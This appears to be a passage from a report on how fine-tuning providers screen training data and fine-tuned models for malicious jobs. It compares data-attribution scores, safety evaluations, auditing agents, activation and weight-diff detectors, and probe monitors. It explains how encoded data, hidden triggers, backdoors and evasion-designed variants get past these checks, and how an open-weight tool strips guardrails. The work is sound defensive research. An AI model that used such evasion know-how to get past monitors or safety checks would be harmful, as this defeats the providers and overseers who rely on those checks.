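Generating the model's own response to every prompt is slow, so in practice the researchers use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt instead. They checked this shortcut on several collections of compliant and refusing responses, and each collection's average score correlated with GPT-4's ratings of its compliance (above 0.9 for all three models). The check covered only averages, and scores for single rows could be much noisier.

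For the main test, the researchers took 10,000 rows from Alpaca or Dolly, removed the highest-scoring 20%, and fine-tuned on the rest. They compared DataShield with two methods based on gradients (GradSafe and Bi-Anchoring), one that trains a separate ranking model (SEAL), and one that uses hidden states (LARF). The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to one standard set of harmful requests, as classified by Llama Guard 3.

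| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| All 10,000 rows | 61.8% | 80.5% |
| Filtered by GradSafe | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| Filtered by Bi-Anchoring | 52.0% | 71.5% |
| Filtered by SEAL | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Filtered by LARF | 39.5% | 50.3% |
| Filtered by DataShield | 32.5% | 47.0% |

DataShield did best, but the resulting model still answered 47% of harmful requests, which makes it far less safe than the original. The comparison also lacks a simple control that removes 20% of the rows at random. DataShield again had the lowest rates for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but some of the other methods' results on Dolly are identical for the two models. That looks like a copying error, so the Llama 3.1 results are more trustworthy.

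Another of the paper's tests shows that how harmful a row looks is a poor predictor of its effect on the model. Zhang and colleagues ranked the rows of Dolly by Llama Guard's estimate of how likely each was to be unsafe. Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on the 1,000 rows rated safest gave harmful answers 55.3% of the time, compared with 40.8% for the 1,000 rated least safe and 21.5% for 1,000 random rows. The rate was 3.3% for the 1,000 rows that DataShield scored lowest.

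### Persona vectors

The same calculation works for other traits if the provider has a direction for the trait to use in place of the compliance direction. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced such directions, called *persona vectors*, for traits such as malice and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They projected training data onto these directions to predict which rows would strengthen a trait, using a score with the same form as DataShield's.

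In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this independently on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used four datasets in which half the rows were bad: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They ranked the rows by several methods, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how malicious its answers were.

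Projection worked well for opinions and medical advice, where the bad rows resembled the trait. It was less reliable for mathematical mistakes, and a simpler version that does not use the model's own response sometimes failed to find the bad rows at all. A wrong sum has no obvious connection with malice, even if training on many of them makes a model slightly more malicious. Gradient-based methods, which need more computation, worked better in these cases.

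Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on real data, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its malice rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of rows that the simpler projection method ranked safest also produced a score of 67, with a malice rating of 0.8. The malice ratings are all low, so the gain in safety is small, but the result shows that a provider can sometimes discard most of a dataset without hurting performance. That is more likely for general conversation, where many rows teach much the same thing, than for a file of specialised facts.

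*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports a similar result for OLMo 2, an openly published model whose training data had accidentally taught it to comply with some harmful requests. Filtering out the rows that the method identified reduced this behaviour by 63% and preserved all the capabilities tested. However, the model was undergoing preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and the method has not been tested on the kind of fine-tuning described here.

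A provider that uses projection has to choose the traits in advance, and one direction may not capture a trait completely. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* reports that harm in encoded prompts was detectable along at least 100 directions, all at right angles to one another. A score based on only one of them could miss harm that appears along the others.

### Comparing training updates

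Hidden states show how a model represents a row. The row's *gradient* is a more direct guide to its effect, because it describes how training on the row would change the weights. If g(z) is the gradient of the training error on row z, and g(z′) is the gradient for a known harmful example z′, one small training step of size η on row z changes the error on z′ by approximately

−η g(z) · g(z′)

If the product of the two gradients is positive, the error on the harmful example falls, so the model becomes more likely to produce the harmful response. A row about arithmetic can therefore score high without resembling the harmful example in any way a reader would notice.

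Kowal and colleagues show mathematically that projection roughly approximates a gradient calculation. Projection leaves out how the weights connect one input to another, which makes it faster and may explain why it did worse on the mathematical mistakes.

A full gradient contains one number for every weight that training can change, often billions, so storing a full gradient for each row is impractical. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compressed the gradient for each part of a layer to 64 numbers and calculated it only for the last four blocks of the model. They used a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to score all 939,343 rows of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, against 43,469 prompts with unsafe responses. They then removed the 20% of rows whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe responses.

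The table shows how often an automated attack made the fine-tuned models give harmful answers. The researchers included random removal in the comparison, along with a filter in which a language model read each row and rated its safety. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) introduced the older gradient method, which selects rows whose gradients are more similar to those of harmful responses than to those of safe ones.

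| Rows removed | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| 20% at random | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% by reading for safety | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% by the older gradient method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| 20% by the new gradient method | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

The new method had the lowest rate for all four models. Reading for safety was little better than removing nothing for three of them. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions stayed about the same. But the improvement is modest, and three of the four models are very small by current standards.

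Gradients and projections may also select different rows. In DataShield's tests, the rows with the highest scores had longer responses than those with the lowest. In six of the 11 main parts of Tulu 3, the gradient method removed rows that were clearly shorter than the ones it kept. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the datasets differ. But Kowal and colleagues also found that scores from projections and ordinary gradient methods often agreed only weakly. A provider can't assume that either kind of score identifies all the rows that matter.

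### Data the model cannot read yet

All of these scores depend on how the model processes a row when it is scored. If a row contains harmful text in an encoding the model doesn't know, the model's hidden states may reflect little more than the unfamiliar characters and show no shift towards compliance. Gradients have a similar weakness, because an update that makes an unreadable string more likely may not resemble one that makes a harmful answer in plain English more likely. Once the model has learned the encoding during training, the same row could receive a very different score.

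*Follow the Gradient* provides indirect evidence that timing matters. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could connect insecure code with the emergent misalignment it causes. They measured how often a random example of insecure code scored higher than a random example of secure code, so guessing would give 50%. For a Mistral model, the figure was 43% with gradients calculated before fine-tuning on insecure code and 87% with gradients calculated after. For a Qwen model, it rose only from 55% to 60%. Both models could read code from the start, so the result doesn't show what would happen with encoded data.

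More direct evidence comes from Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Their method, SALVE, looks for an instruction that would make the model behave as if it had been trained on the file. In the notation used earlier for training, it searches for the instruction s that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | s, uᵢ; θ)

SALVE changes only the instruction, whereas training changes the model's weights. It starts with a string of numbers in place of words, adjusts them to fit the data, and asks the model to express the result in English. It then builds up the instruction sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the responses. Given lists of numbers from a teacher model with a favourite animal, SALVE recovered an instruction that named the animal in 18 of 20 runs.

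Hu and colleagues also applied SALVE to harmful encoded data, using two models and four encodings. When the model had already learned the encoding, at least one of the four runs in every case produced an instruction that was openly harmful or mentioned harmful topics. When it had not, the instructions were generic in all but one case, so they usually gave no sign that the data was harmful.

This control changed the model but not the data, so it doesn't show how often an honest customer's encoded file would produce an alarming instruction. In a separate test on randomly chosen preference data, the recovered instructions almost never expressed the unwanted traits the researchers were looking for. That result is encouraging, but the data in that test was readable, not encoded.

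These findings suggest that a provider should rescore the file during training, using *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at intermediate stages. If some rows looked neutral at first but scored high once the model had learned the encoding, the provider could stop the job before the customer received a model. He, Xia and Henderson propose using more checkpoints to find rows that are harmful throughout training, though they had readable data in mind. For encoded files, the case for rescoring is still an inference, because Hu and colleagues started with models that had already learned the encoding and did not follow a job from beginning to end.

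Rescoring with projections would probably work only during part of training. DataShield's score is the difference between the response in the file and what the model would produce itself, and this difference shrinks as the model learns to respond like the file. A checkpoint from too early in training can't decode the row, while one from too late may already behave as the row teaches. The provider could avoid the second problem by also checking whether the model's own responses had become more compliant since training began.

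The provider would also need a direction that still works at later checkpoints. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions taken from early in a model's original training could still steer its behaviour after all the later stages. Those stages were a developer's ordinary training, though, and a customer's file might disturb the direction more. Recalculating the direction at each checkpoint from the provider's own reference set would be safer, and it takes only a few hundred responses.

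### Cost, access and lost rows

DataShield took half an hour to score 10,000 Alpaca rows with Llama 3 8B on one graphics processor. LARF took about ten minutes, Bi-Anchoring 3.5 hours, GradSafe 6.5 hours, and SEAL 40 hours on two processors. Compression and a small scoring model let Reddy and colleagues score nearly a million rows in about an hour on eight more powerful processors. Rescoring the data at each checkpoint multiplies the computing time by the number of checkpoints, although a provider could score a sample of rows each time.

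A small model's scores may not be reliable for a larger model. For Tulu 3, scores from Qwen 3 0.6B also helped Llama and Olmo models. But when Reddy and colleagues used the fine-tuned Qwen model to compare insecure code with harmful answers from Mistral, insecure code outscored secure code only 25% of the time, far worse than guessing. A small model may also be unable to learn an encoding that the customer's model can learn, in which case rescoring with it would reveal nothing.

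DataShield needs access to the model's hidden states, and gradient methods need its weights. A provider that runs its own models has both, but a company that resells fine-tuning of another developer's closed model may have neither. It would then have to score the data with an open model as a substitute or ask the developer to score it.

The main drawback for honest customers is lost training data. These methods rank rows, so there is always a top 20%, even in a harmless file. In DataShield's tests on Dolly, brainstorming and open-ended questions were much more common among the high-scoring rows, while classification and extracting information from a passage were more common among the low-scoring ones. This is consistent with the earlier finding that training on sentiment labels barely affects safety. But a customer who wants a brainstorming assistant would lose many of the rows that teach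 brainstorming.

A filter can remove rows that protect the model. The gradient method discarded about 40% of the rows in two parts of Tulu 3 that consist of safety examples, and at least some of those rows were refusals of harmful requests. For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack's success rate fell from 38.0% with no filtering to 30.3% when the filter removed 20% of the rows, but rose to 39.0% when it removed 40%.

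A provider could avoid deleting a fixed share of every file by removing only rows that score above a threshold set using honest customers' files. It could also leave the file intact and use the average score to decide how thoroughly to test the finished model. DataShield's averages tracked compliance closely across whole collections of responses, so they may be more reliable for this purpose than the scores of individual rows.

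## What can be checked after training, and how do the checks combine?

After training, the provider can test the model itself instead of predicting how a file will affect it. Microsoft and OpenAI both run a set of safety tests on the model and limit how many harmful answers it may give.

### The standard safety evaluation

Before a customer can deploy a fine-tuned model, Microsoft simulates conversations with it and looks for harmful answers in the four categories that the data check covers. Microsoft tests its base models with the same approach. If the fine-tuned model fails, Microsoft tells the customer which categories it failed and doesn't charge for the training. Customers can't change the thresholds, and Microsoft stores only the verdict. OpenAI also tells the customer which of its 13 categories the model failed.

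This kind of test can catch a model like the study assistant, whose harmless file weakened its refusals and would pass any scan of the text. But it also adds a way for an honest customer's job to fail. In the log posted in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, OpenAI's service began the evaluation as soon as training finished, restarted it 11 minutes later because of an internal error, and failed the job after the last attempt. Other customers reported the same error with different files. Blocking a model that the provider couldn't finish testing is the safe choice, but it leaves honest customers without a model when the test itself breaks.

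The same file can also pass at one time and fail at another. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer's model for planning data analysis failed OpenAI's evaluation, and so did a model trained on an older file that had once passed with the same settings. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI then released an update to prevent this. Customers who add refusal examples so that the model refuses again may fail the data scan instead. A participant in the first thread pointed out that such examples contain the requests the scan looks for.

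The provider has to test every copy of the model that the customer can use, including checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. Microsoft lets customers pause a job and deploy the resulting checkpoint, but only after a safety evaluation. OpenAI saves a checkpoint after each pass through the data and makes the last three available. Its guide describes testing the finished model and doesn't mention testing the checkpoints separately.

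### Why a harmful model can pass

A safety evaluation measures how a model responds to the test inputs. Some fine-tuned models misbehave only on inputs of a particular form. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a *backdoor*, and the input feature that activates it a *trigger*. The trigger can be a string of characters, a topic or a standing instruction, and encoded text can work in much the same way.

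Suppose a model answers 90% of harmful requests written in the form it learned from the training file, but only 2% of those written in plain English. A test of 330 plain requests will find about seven harmful answers, which may well be within the provider's limit. Using 3,300 plain requests would measure the 2% rate more precisely but wouldn't reveal the 90% rate.

To find the hidden behaviour, the provider needs *attack-specific elicitation*, which means testing the model with inputs in the same form as its training data. Egler and colleagues found that their maliciously fine-tuned models appeared relatively safe under standard tests and that only this method revealed some of the attacks. In their illustration, the rate of harmful answers is 4% on standard requests and 57% on requests adapted to the training data.

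The provider first has to work out the form from the file. It can then convert a standard set of harmful requests into that form, send them to the model, convert the answers back into plain text if necessary, and score them as usual. These later steps are routine, but working out the form requires noticing what is unusual about the file and guessing how the model would respond to it. Egler and colleagues gave this job to an auditing agent.

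### The auditing agent

The agent is Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to investigate a fine-tuning job and score its risk from 0 to 10. It can use several tools, in any order and any number of times. It can read individual rows, or get a summary of the whole file from a smaller model that reads it in blocks. It can put the same question to the original model and the fine-tuned model. It can also run Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful requests, as written or adapted to the training data, and write short programs to encode and decode text.

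The researchers tested the agent on eight malicious jobs and five harmless ones, all run through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Two of the malicious jobs used encoded data, and two relied on a special standing instruction. One hid a few harmful rows in an otherwise harmless file. Another taught the model to write insecure code, and a variant taught it to do so only when a trigger was present. The last used number sequences from a misaligned teacher model, as in subliminal learning. The harmless files included general instructions, protein data, text in Kashmiri and insecure code written for teaching.

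The agent audited every job 20 times with each combination of tools, for a total of more than 1,400 audits. The table shows how often it flagged the malicious jobs.

| Tools | At 1% false positives | At 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
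| Training data, questions and standard requests | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions and adapted requests | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with a summary of the file | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools, including programs | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models was almost useless when the agent couldn't see the training data, because it had no basis for choosing questions. At a 1% false positive rate, the agent did better with adapted requests than with standard ones, as expected if some of the models misbehave only on inputs of a certain form.

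The 4.2% figure probably reflects the small number of harmless audits rather than a mistake. At a 5% false positive rate, that row is almost the same as the one below it. At 1%, only one of the 100 harmless audits may exceed the threshold, so two or three unusually high scores can raise the threshold enough to eliminate most of the detections. The 56.2% figure could be distorted in the same way.

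### Which attacks the agent caught

With all the tools and a 1% false positive rate, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. It did worst on the number sequences, and when it flagged that job, it often suspected the wrong attack.

When Claude could only sample the file, it usually missed the small group of harmful rows. It found them through the summary of the whole file. For the jobs that relied on a standing instruction, it could often explain the purpose of the attack and then confirm this by testing the model. The model with a trigger received some of the highest risk scores, but the researchers suspect that Claude's training data described similar backdoors, so a less well-known trigger might be harder to detect.

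Giving the agent more tools also raised the risk scores of some harmless jobs. The agent often rated the protein file as risky because it mistook the contents for false medical information. It had better reason to suspect the insecure code for teaching, since someone could use a model trained on that code to get working exploits. Egler and colleagues acknowledge the more basic problem that a capable auditor can get harmful answers out of a harmless model if it tries hard enough.

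Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original helps separate damage done by the file from weaknesses the model already had. The comparison is less informative for encoded requests, since the original may give a safe answer only because it can't read the question. It also shows how the model changed, but a change for the worse doesn't prove that the customer was malicious, because an honest customer's file can cause one too.

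The researchers expect the agent to miss attacks it can't understand from the data, such as better-hidden messages and triggers that depend on meaning instead of a fixed string. A stronger auditor should help with some of these. With the training data and questions alone, Claude detected 20.3% and OpenAI's o3, the other leading model they tried, detected 16.6%. Both models are now more than a year old.

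An audit with those two tools took about 24 steps and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. A provider could therefore afford to audit every job, at least with the simpler tools. Egler and colleagues also tried a more expensive setup, in which a lead auditor reads the results of ten audits and investigates further. With the same two tools, it detected 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false alarms, while one agent detected 5.6%. But if this test also included about 100 audits of harmless jobs, zero false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

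### CANARY

Auditing agents look for bad behaviour, so they have to find an input that produces it. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the model's hidden states before and after training, which requires no generated text or examples of harmful requests.

The method sends the same 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through both models and records the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. The difference between the two, Δh, contains everything that training changed at that point, including changes of style. To separate these, CANARY uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that breaks a hidden state down into a limited number of features. It sets the features associated with style to zero, rebuilds the difference from the rest, and takes the squared length:

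S = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(Δh)))‖²

Enc finds the features, mask removes the ones related to style, and Dec rebuilds the hidden state. Suppose training moved the hidden state by 3 along a style feature and by 1 and 2 along two others, with all three at right angles. The squared length of the whole difference is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, but the score leaves out the style feature and is 1 + 4 = 5. The provider averages the scores over all the prompts and compares the average with the scores of models it knows are clean.

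Parekh reports results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, CANARY reached 1.000 when 1% of the training rows contained harmful medical advice. A method that exaggerates the difference between the two models' outputs detected nothing until the share was 7.5%. CANARY couldn't distinguish models trained on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens from the clean ones, so it wasn't reacting to just any change in the data.

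It did less well on SmolLM2-1.7B, with an AUROC of about 0.82 at 5% contamination, because the scores of clean models varied much more. It also did less well on Qwen trained with LoRA at rank 4, where the AUROC ranged from 0.815 to 0.862. Parekh treats using LoRA to evade detection as self-defeating, since LoRA also limits how much harm the training can do, but the paper doesn't measure how harmful the LoRA models were. LoRA is also an ordinary, cheap way to fine-tune a model, so a provider might use it for all its customers.

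Parekh explains both results with a formula for the smallest share of harmful rows that CANARY can detect:

r* = Φ⁻¹(A) σ√2 / c

A is the AUROC the provider wants, and Φ⁻¹ converts it into a number of standard deviations. σ is the spread of clean scores, and c is how much the score rises per unit of contamination. The formula shows why noisy scores and small changes are a problem. However, it assumes that the score rises in proportion to the share of harmful rows. In the main experiment, the gap between clean and contaminated models barely grew, from 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination to 3.67 at 20%, so the score may depend on something other than the amount of harmful data.

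All four models tested had at most about two billion weights, and the harmful rows were readable. The paper doesn't show whether CANARY would detect a model that misbehaves only on encoded requests. Ordinary prompts might not activate what such a model has learned.

CANARY could still help the provider decide what to test. The highest-scoring prompts produced harmful answers 97% of the time, compared with 23% for those in the middle of the ranking. An auditing agent could start with the high-scoring prompts instead of choosing its own.

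### What different comparisons can see

Later work supports the concern about ordinary prompts. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several methods for finding what fine-tuning changed. They built five backdoored models from Qwen3.5-4B and tested the methods without access to the triggers or the training data. Some methods compared the models' weights, others compared their hidden states on ordinary text, and one compared their next-token probabilities.

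The weight comparison subtracts the original weights from the new ones and splits the result into its main directions:

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each vᵢ is a pattern that the changed weights respond to, uᵢ is what they add to the hidden state in response, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. The researchers translated each uᵢ into a ranked list of words. If a model has learned to mention whales whenever it sees a trigger, "whale" should appear near the top of a list. The best version of this method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

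This doesn't mean that it would detect 11 backdoors in 12, because the researchers knew which words to look for, while a provider would have to pick them out of 16 lists for every layer of the model. The researchers also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. A provider that compares a fine-tuned model only with the original can therefore mistake the ordinary effects of fine-tuning for a backdoor, so it also needs harmless fine-tuned models for comparison.

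Petrowitsch and colleagues then tested variants designed to evade particular methods. One kind left little trace on ordinary text and defeated the comparisons of hidden states and outputs, but the best weight comparison still mostly worked. Another kind defeated the weight comparisons but not the others. No single method worked against both kinds. The researchers made these variants by controlling the training procedure or altering the weights, which a customer who only uploads a file can't do directly.

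Checking how a model represents harm can still miss a change in its behaviour. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) describes behavioural tests as slow, incomplete and easy to evade, and proposes checking whether a model's hidden states still separate harmful content from harmless content. In models with safety training, the separation is roughly four to eight standard deviations. Among 14 models, the first stage of the check missed two altered ones, including one that had kept this separation but behaved differently. This fits the DataShield result, in which a fine-tuned model still seemed to recognise harmful requests but answered them.

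### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious, and audits all of them with Egler and colleagues' agent. At a detection rate of 56%, the agent catches 56 malicious jobs and misses 44. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless jobs. So about 5% of the 1,055 jobs it flags are malicious.

In general, if π is the share of jobs that are malicious, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

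πD / [πD + (1 − π)F]

When malicious jobs are rare, the false positive rate F matters far more than the detection rate D. If the agent caught all 100 malicious jobs, the share of flagged jobs that are malicious would rise only from 5% to 9%. If it still caught 56 but F fell to 0.1%, the share would be 36%.

The same calculation applies to CANARY. Parekh suggests an alarm threshold two standard deviations above the average clean score, which about 2.3% of clean models would exceed if the scores follow a normal distribution. A provider with 100,000 jobs would then get about 2,300 false alarms. Even with an AUROC close to 1 and every malicious job caught, only 4% of the alarms would be right.

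For half of its alarms to be correct while it catches 56 malicious jobs, the agent could raise at most 56 false alarms among 99,900 harmless jobs, a rate of 0.056%, or about one in 1,800. Checking that a detector is this accurate would take many thousands of different harmless jobs, and Egler and colleagues had five. Providers have a large supply of real jobs to test on, though some of those may be malicious without anyone knowing.

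An alarm that is right 5% of the time can still be useful, because a flagged job is about 50 times as likely to be malicious as an average one. That is a good reason to delay deployment and look more closely, but not to close a customer's account. If a second check keeps 80% of the correct alarms and dismisses 98% of the false ones, about 45 malicious jobs and 20 harmless ones will remain flagged, so roughly two alarms in three will be right. This assumes that the two checks don't make mistakes on the same files, but an unusual, harmless protein file might well trigger both.

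### When two checks fail on the same data

The same problem affects missed attacks. Suppose a provider has two checks, each of which misses 20% of malicious jobs, and acts if either flags a job. If the misses are independent, the provider misses only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of malicious jobs. If both checks always miss the same jobs, it still misses 20%.

Most pairs of checks lie somewhere in between. If each misses a share m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

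m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m at 20% and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.08 = 12%, three times the figure for independent checks.

The correlation between the checks' misses depends on which attacks the provider faces. If 80 of 100 malicious files are openly harmful and 20 are encoded, two moderation classifiers that catch every openly harmful file and no encoded one will both miss the same 20 files. If malicious customers then switch entirely to encoded data, both classifiers will miss every malicious file. A provider that measured them only on openly harmful files would have expected no misses.

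Egler and colleagues' lead auditor may show this effect. With the training data and questions, one agent flagged 20.3% of malicious jobs at a false positive rate of 1%. If ten such audits failed independently, at least one would flag a malicious job about 90% of the time. The lead auditor, which could read all ten, flagged only 50.7%. The comparison is rough because the lead auditor didn't flag a job whenever a single audit did, a rule that would have produced more false positives. But ten audits by the same model with the same tools are likely to have trouble with the same attacks.

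More flags don't help if they fall on the wrong rows. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged nothing in most of the researchers' malicious files. It flagged the most rows in the two files built on a public dataset, where it flags 10.75% of the ordinary rows. One of those files hid a few harmful rows among the ordinary ones, and the classifier flagged none of the harmful rows.

A provider can reduce the overlap by choosing checks that use different evidence. A decoder followed by a classifier can catch text that the classifier alone can't read. A behavioural test can catch weakened refusals that have no visible cause in the file, and a comparison of weights may catch a backdoor that doesn't affect the model's responses to ordinary prompts. To measure how much a new check adds, the provider should run it on the malicious test jobs that the existing checks missed, because its overall detection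 rate may come mostly from jobs they already catch.

If a provider audits only the jobs that the data scan flags, it saves money, but the auditing agent never sees a file that passed the scan. Auditing every job avoids this. If that is too expensive, the provider can audit the flagged jobs and a random sample of the rest, which also lets it estimate how much the scan misses.

### Monitoring the model in use

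Unlike earlier checks, monitoring conversations after deployment doesn't require the provider to guess what form of input makes the model misbehave, because a malicious customer has to use it in those conversations.

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organisation repeatedly makes high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI can also delay an answer while it runs further checks. If a customer supplies an identifier for each user of its product, OpenAI can block individual users, currently for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only GPT-4.1 models, so this process may not cover the models that customers fine-tune that way.

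A monitor has more than one chance to catch someone who repeatedly misuses a model. If it catches 20% of harmful requests, and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches at least one of ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But if all ten are in an encoding that the monitor can't read, it will probably miss them all. If a provider uses the same moderation classifier to scan files and to filter conversations, encoded conversations will probably pass the filter just as the encoded data passed the scan. Monitors that look for suspicious text catch more encoded conversations, but they still miss some.

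*Probe monitors* use different evidence. Youstra and colleagues, in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, read the fine-tuned model's hidden state at the last token of a request and calculate

p = σ(w · h + b)

This has the same form as the last step of a moderation classifier, but h comes from the customer's model, which has learned the encoding. The weights w and the starting value b are learned from examples labelled harmful or harmless. The provider could block requests with a high p and send those in a middle range for review. This adds little computation, because the model already produces h.

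The researchers trained one probe on hidden states from several fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, four of them with different encodings. It was 100% accurate on new prompts in those encodings. It caught 96.8% and 99.3% of harmful prompts in two new encodings that resembled familiar ones, and 99.5% in a new kind of encoding. On plain text from models fine-tuned for legitimate purposes, its accuracy was at least 99.6%. The probe outperformed the Claude monitor most in one of the encodings that hid messages in ordinary-looking lines, where it caught every harmful prompt and Claude missed more than half.

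A probe trained only on plain text did much worse on encodings, but adding a single kind of encoding to its training improved it dramatically. Youstra and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents harm in a similar way whatever the encoding. However, every encoded prompt in the test was harmful, so a probe that had learned to flag anything encoded would have scored just as well. Testing the probe on harmless encoded requests would show which explanation is right and whether it flags honest customers who work with encoded text.

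The researchers did not test the probe against customers who try to defeat it. The probe reads the hidden states of a model that the customer has trained, so a malicious file might defeat it by changing those states. A classifier would fail for a different reason, because it cannot read the text, so the two monitors may still work better together than either alone.

Both checks judge one request at a time. Davies, Winsor and colleagues argue in the conference version of their work, *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), that the limits of row-level checks apply to conversations as well as to training rows. They therefore recommend work on defences that examine many samples together.

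A reviewer of a deployed model could look at a customer's conversations as a set and compare them with the training file. Counting flags isn't enough, because false flags build up over an honest customer's many requests, as they do in a large file. The reviewer would also need records. If the provider has kept only a pass or fail from the safety evaluation, nobody can see which answers came close to the limit.

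## When can the data not be screened at all?

A provider can't scan the data when somebody trains a downloaded model on their own computer, because it never receives that data. In other jobs, the provider takes part in the training, but the data stays encrypted or with its owner, or the model writes the training text while the job is running. Some data arrives complete and readable, but nobody available can judge whether it is malicious.

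### Models that people train themselves

A model is *open-weight* if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can fine-tune it on hardware they own or rent, where no provider scans the data, tests the fine-tuned model or monitors its conversations. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra describes a study of several open-weight models. It found that they were nearly as capable as the leading closed models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap.

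Some methods of removing safeguards don't use a training file. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a report first published by the Financial Times, describes a free tool that does this. Journalists used it on Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The tool's creator says people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, and that such models have been downloaded 13 million times. The tool changes the weights directly, so requiring every fine-tuning file to pass a scan would not affect it.

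A developer can still test the original model before releasing it, and a website that hosts models can test the altered versions that people publish, but not the ones they keep to themselves. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. However, the test shows only the most dangerous model that one team could make with the methods of the time, and a developer can't recall the weights if somebody later makes a more dangerous one.

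Keeping all weights closed would also have drawbacks. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated an attack on its servers in 2026. Safeguards on closed models blocked some of the work because they misclassified it as an attack, so the company used open-weight models instead.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

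A developer that can't screen later training can try to make it less effective. One way is to remove dangerous material from the *pretraining* data, the very large collection of text from which a model first learns. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning intended to restore the knowledge, and their general abilities did not suffer. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that this kind of filtering can be more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added later. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and it took part in the research.)

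In October 2026, a team that included AISI researchers reported a similar test on protein language models, which learn to predict the building blocks of proteins much as a chatbot learns to predict words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, some on all the available proteins and others on data without viral proteins. Each filtered model had an unfiltered counterpart of the same size, so the researchers could measure both what filtering removed and how much of it fine-tuning restored.

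Filtering selectively limited the models' ability to make predictions about viral proteins. One test measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, using a correlation on which 1 is a perfect score. From the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196. With viral proteins filtered out of the training data, it rose by only 0.071. The score for other proteins rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering. Filtering therefore had the greatest effect on large models, because it prevented most of the improvement on viral proteins that otherwise came with size.

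Fine-tuning the models on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and cost less than $80 in computing time even in the most expensive case. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger ones. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

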